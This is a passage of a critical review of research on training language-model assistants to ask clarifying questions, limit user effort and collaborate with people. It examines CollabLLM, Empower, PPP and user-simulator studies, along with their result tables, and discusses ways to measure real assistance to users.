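| Articles (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs (pass rate) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (accuracy) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, articles | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, programs | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The trained model did best on all three tasks, but it beat the prompted model by only 2 to 4 points. The 18.5% improvement Wu and colleagues report is an average of relative gains. The maths test had at most 200 problems, so the 4-point gain there represents eight problems or fewer and could be chance. The prompt alone produced between a quarter and three fifths of the trained model's improvement over the untrained model. Interactivity rose much more, as expected, because the reward includes a rating of it.

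A better test of ability is whether the model asked at the right times. Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages, where some of the questions are ambiguous, to test the model they had trained on programming. The model asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If training had replaced a random fifth of the model's direct answers with questions, it would have asked just as often in the clear cases but in only 33% of the ambiguous ones. The extra 20 percentage points suggest that the model got better at noticing ambiguity, or readier to act on it. Wu and colleagues did not report results for the prompted model on this test, so a prompt might have had a similar effect.

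### The study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three models for at least eight turns, without knowing which it was, and gave ratings from 1 to 10.

Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. The reported 17.6% rise in satisfaction matches the difference between these two figures. People also spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the untrained one, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one.

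The prompted model was slow, which is the best sign that training taught more than a style of conversation. Both models asked questions, but one participant complained that the prompted model asked the same ones "over and over". The prompt did not give it the skill of knowing which questions to ask and when to stop. The trained model had this fault too, since one of its users had to repeat information.

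The evidence about the documents is weaker because the participants rated their own work. The experiments with RLHF showed that people can approve of an answer that is no better, and an assistant that asks about someone's ideas may make that person like the result more. Ratings from independent readers who did not know which model had helped would be a better test.

### Leaving the decisions to the person

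Questions also interrupt people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types, without asking questions. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Their method, Empower, aims to make the assistant write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

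The name comes from empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Ellis and colleagues use the version

I(a ; f | s)

where s is the text so far, a is the next token the person writes and f is the text that follows later. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about f. It can never exceed the uncertainty about a itself. If anyone could have guessed the next token, writing it has little influence on the future, and the assistant may as well do it.

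To build a training example, the method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and keeps the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | s) < η

where P comes from a language model that has not seen the programming problem. With η = 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above about 0.8. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.25 after five, so the example ends after the fourth. The assistant then learns by supervised fine-tuning to write those four tokens and stop. The training objective is still imitation, and empowerment determines only how much of the program to imitate.

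Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with a larger language model in place of the programmer. For each of 554 competition problems, this simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, added up to ten tokens of its own, and repeated the process. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants. Those others included untrained models and models fine-tuned on continuations of fixed or random length.

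| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Five of the six differences are well beyond the margin of error. The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the largest such gain in the detailed results is about 191%, so the average must be lower.

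These results don't show that the assistant helped, because the table has no row for the programmer working alone. The simulated programmer was a much larger model than most of the assistants, and it could not change code after accepting it. A bad suggestion could therefore ruin a program that the programmer would have got right alone. Empower may have done best partly because it did less damage. The assistant's size made little difference, which fits this explanation.

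In the study with people, 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One used Empower and the other was the untrained Llama model, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Fourteen participants said they would rather use Empower in practice (p = 0.015). Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the Llama model, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the Llama model's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower.

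Ellis and colleagues do not report whether people finished more programs or finished them sooner. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer from it, about 17 on average compared with about 21 from the other assistant. They evidently liked being interrupted less, which is a real benefit but a different one from writing better code. The study used η = 4, which admits continuations with a probability as low as 6%, because participants in a pilot had preferred it. This made the assistant much less cautious than the one in the simulations.

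### Rewarding considerate questions

An assistant that is allowed to ask questions can still ask bad ones, so *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces PPP, a training method that penalizes agents for demanding effort from the user. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. In PPP, one of these tools lets the agent question a simulated user. The agent receives a deliberately vague request, while the simulated user has the precise original.

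The reward is the sum of three parts:

1. A score for the task itself.
2. A bonus of 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the original request. Each question the user cannot answer costs 0.1, and each one that would require extra work, such as reading the code, costs 0.5.
3. A bonus of 0.05 for respecting the user's preference about how to communicate, such as asking questions only at the beginning, with a penalty for violations.

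An agent that scores 0.8 on the task and respects the preference gets a reward of 0.90 if it asks an easy question, but only 0.35 if its question makes the user go and read the code.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, on two tasks: finding the functions a programmer would have to change to fix a reported bug, and answering difficult questions by searching documents. They also trained a version with the task reward alone. In the table, the score for asking is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. The score for preferences is, among sessions with questions, the percentage in which the agent respected the user's preference.

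| | Finding functions: task | Asking | Preferences | Research: task | Asking | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at adapting to preferences, by 12 and 17 points on the two tasks. It hardly changed the score for asking questions, which fell by 1 point on one task and rose by 2 on the other. The final scores therefore support a decline only for preferences, although Sun and colleagues describe a gradual decline in both during training.

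The extra rewards changed what the user had to put up with but made no real difference to how well the agent did the tasks. This was a change in ability as well as tone, because an agent has to work out what is missing from a request before it can ask for it. Before training, letting the agent ask questions did not improve its results. After training, it asked at least one question for every vague request about functions, up from half, and still seldom asked when the request was precise.

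The gains were also narrow, since learning to spare the user effort did not make the agent attend to the user's other wishes. Training without the reward for preferences, but with the one for considerate questions, lowered the agent's score for preferences on the first task from 69 to 47. The fully trained agent did improve on eight preferences it had not seen in training, so there was some transfer within that category.

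A study with 33 people who had programming experience suggests the same. It covered 100 programming tasks, each with three agents. The trained agent received an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the starting model and 85% for GPT-5. Sun and colleagues conclude that training made the agent more pleasant to work with but no better at solving the problems. However, they had trained it only to find functions, while the study required it to repair them.

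### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

All these methods depend on a model of the user, and the simplest is a chatbot told to act like a person. Such a chatbot tends to be more cooperative and orderly than real people. In the PPP experiment, the trained agent almost never asked simulated users questions that would have taken a lot of work to answer, but it asked real participants more of these questions than the other agents did. Some participants complained that its questions were excessive or generic.

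Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of user simulator matters. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reinforcement learning method and AI judges, and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots.

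They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one, and continued from there. The table compares these results with automatic ones. WildBench is a set of real requests, and a model wins a comparison if its reply satisfies more items on a checklist.

| Assistant trained with | Judges' score with the role-playing user | Judges' score with the fine-tuned user | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
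|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points in conversations with that simulator but showed no measurable gain with people. A developer who tested it only with that simulator would have thought the training was a great success. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of the time with people, a modest improvement over the 50% that would be a tie.

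Making the role-playing user more realistic helped a little. When the model playing the user began with a real person's first message and adopted a personality, such as an impatient one, the assistant trained with it won 61% of WildBench comparisons with the untrained assistant. Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant further gain. A larger fine-tuned simulator did produce a better assistant, probably because it imitates real messages more accurately, whereas a stronger chatbot only plays a more fluent user.

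On the WildBench checklists, the better assistant gained most in clarity, specific detail, and neutrality and cultural sensitivity. It did not improve significantly in numerical accuracy or in the correctness of its code. Suh and colleagues conclude that training changed how the assistant engages with people but had little effect on its ability to solve problems. The participants chose between replies and nobody graded the finished texts, so their votes measure approval, much as Chatbot Arena's do.

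Role-playing users can still be useful in training. Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used them, and real people still preferred the trained models. One likely reason is that their rewards included a check of the final result against a known goal, so a model could not earn the full reward just by pleasing an unrealistic user. Suh and colleagues relied on AI judges alone, but they also used a much smaller assistant, and the experiments differ in too many ways to settle the cause.

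### The CollabLLM method on a newer model

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, applied the CollabLLM method to Qwen3.5-2B, then tested the model by having it answer a question and write the user's next message. An AI judge decided whether that message was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. A model that has learned what its answers lead to should be able to write such a follow-up.

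Most models fail this test, however good they are at answering. Across eight Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose with size from 42% to 97%, but follow-up rates on the same problems never exceeded 1% when the models always chose their most probable token. The models usually repeated the original question instead of reacting to the answer.

The researchers trained the model on conversations about 200 maths problems, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. Neither method trained it to write the user's messages.

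| | Accuracy on GSM8K | Follow-ups, IFBench | Follow-ups, GPQA | Follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

Both methods raised the follow-up rate on subjects outside the training data. Fine-tuning raised it far more but lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy by over a third, while reinforcement learning caused no loss of accuracy. Earlier comparisons also found that imitation usually did more damage to other skills.

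Reinforcement learning may not have given the model a new ability. When Shekkizhar and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1, the untrained model wrote genuine follow-ups on 21.7% of the IFBench prompts and 7.6% of the GPQA questions. Raising the temperature thus had a larger effect than reinforcement learning on one test and nearly as large an effect on the other. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than temperature. The experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show whether a model that can write a plausible reply from the user is better at helping one.

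### Measuring help directly

None of these studies reports how much better people did with an assistant than without one. Wu, Sun, Suh and their colleagues gave every participant an assistant. Ellis and colleagues had people work alone first and then attempt the same problem with help, so a comparison, had they published one, would not have separated the assistant's contribution from the effect of practice.

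Several researchers want evaluation to move in this direction. Wu and colleagues object that most work on AI measures fully automated tasks, although people remain involved in many real ones. They argue that ignoring those people misses chances to catch errors, and that a model used in medicine should ask an expert to confirm its answer when it is unsure. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers should put people's needs first at every stage, from choosing data to evaluation, and should stop treating accuracy as the ultimate goal.

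Ellis and colleagues offer a concrete formula, the discounted pass rate. A wrong program scores 0 and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

so that the score falls with the person's effort, and writing costs five times as much as reading. The score becomes an assistive metric if one subtracts what the same person would have scored alone. Suppose someone can always solve a problem by writing 400 tokens, which scores 0.82. An assistant that writes the entire program leaves them 400 tokens to read. If it is always right, the score is 0.96 and the assistant has contributed 0.14. If it is right 80% of the time and the person cannot repair the rest, the average score is 0.77, and the person would have been better off without it.

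The result depends heavily on the weights given to reading and writing. If reading a token counted as much as writing one, even the perfect assistant would contribute nothing, because the person would have to read as many tokens as they would have written. Somebody has to choose the weights, and an experienced programmer and a beginner would probably need different ones.

### Objections and replies

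Cost is the most obvious obstacle to using people in place of the simulator. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, with an average length of 28 minutes. Sun and colleagues trained for 200 steps with what appears to be 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each, or about 100,000 attempts. At the same price and average length, that many conversations with people would have cost over $1 million and taken nearly 50,000 hours.

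Developers could avoid most of this by training with simulated users and using real ones only to choose between finished versions. Suh and colleagues suggest a cheaper filter before that stage, testing each assistant with simulators that were not used in its training. In their study, this gave the same ranking as people did, but people compared only three assistants, so the agreement needs more testing.

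Measurements of people are also noisy. By the standard calculation, an experimenter needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, and about 1,560 to detect a rise from 50% to 55%. None of the four user studies was that large, and many differences between versions of a model will be smaller than five percentage points. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by testing each person both with and without help, on different problems and in random order. They can also reserve such studies for major releases, where a benefit too small to detect with a few thousand people may not matter much.

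A more fundamental objection is that helping people may be the wrong target if a system can soon do the whole job. GPT-5's results in Sun and colleagues' study support this view. It asked questions far less often than the agent trained to collaborate but received about the same rating, presumably because it solved more of the problems. Training for collaboration can also make a model worse at working alone. In the same study, it slightly lowered the agent's success rate on precise programming requests, from 55.8% to about 53%.

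An assistive metric can still be compatible with automation. The discounted pass rate is highest for an assistant that does everything correctly and leaves the person little to read. It penalises automation that fails or takes too long to check, so readable solutions matter. Even a more capable system has to guess any preference the user hasn't stated, unless it asks. Asking is worthwhile when it would inconvenience the user less than a wrong guess would.

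It may be harder to agree on what counts as help. Ziems and colleagues point out that people define benefit differently and that models affect people who never use them. If a model writes a doctor's notes, a metric based on the doctor's time would miss an error that harms the patient. Also measuring the patient's health would fix this but make the study longer and more expensive.

An assistive metric can rise because people get worse at working without help. If a year of relying on a tutoring program lowers a student's unaided score from 50 to 40 while the aided score stays at 70, the program's score, which is the difference between the two, rises from 20 to 30. Comparing the student with similar students who never used the program, or keeping the original unaided score as the baseline, would expose the loss. Both require following people for months, whereas the user studies of these assistants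 measured single sessions.
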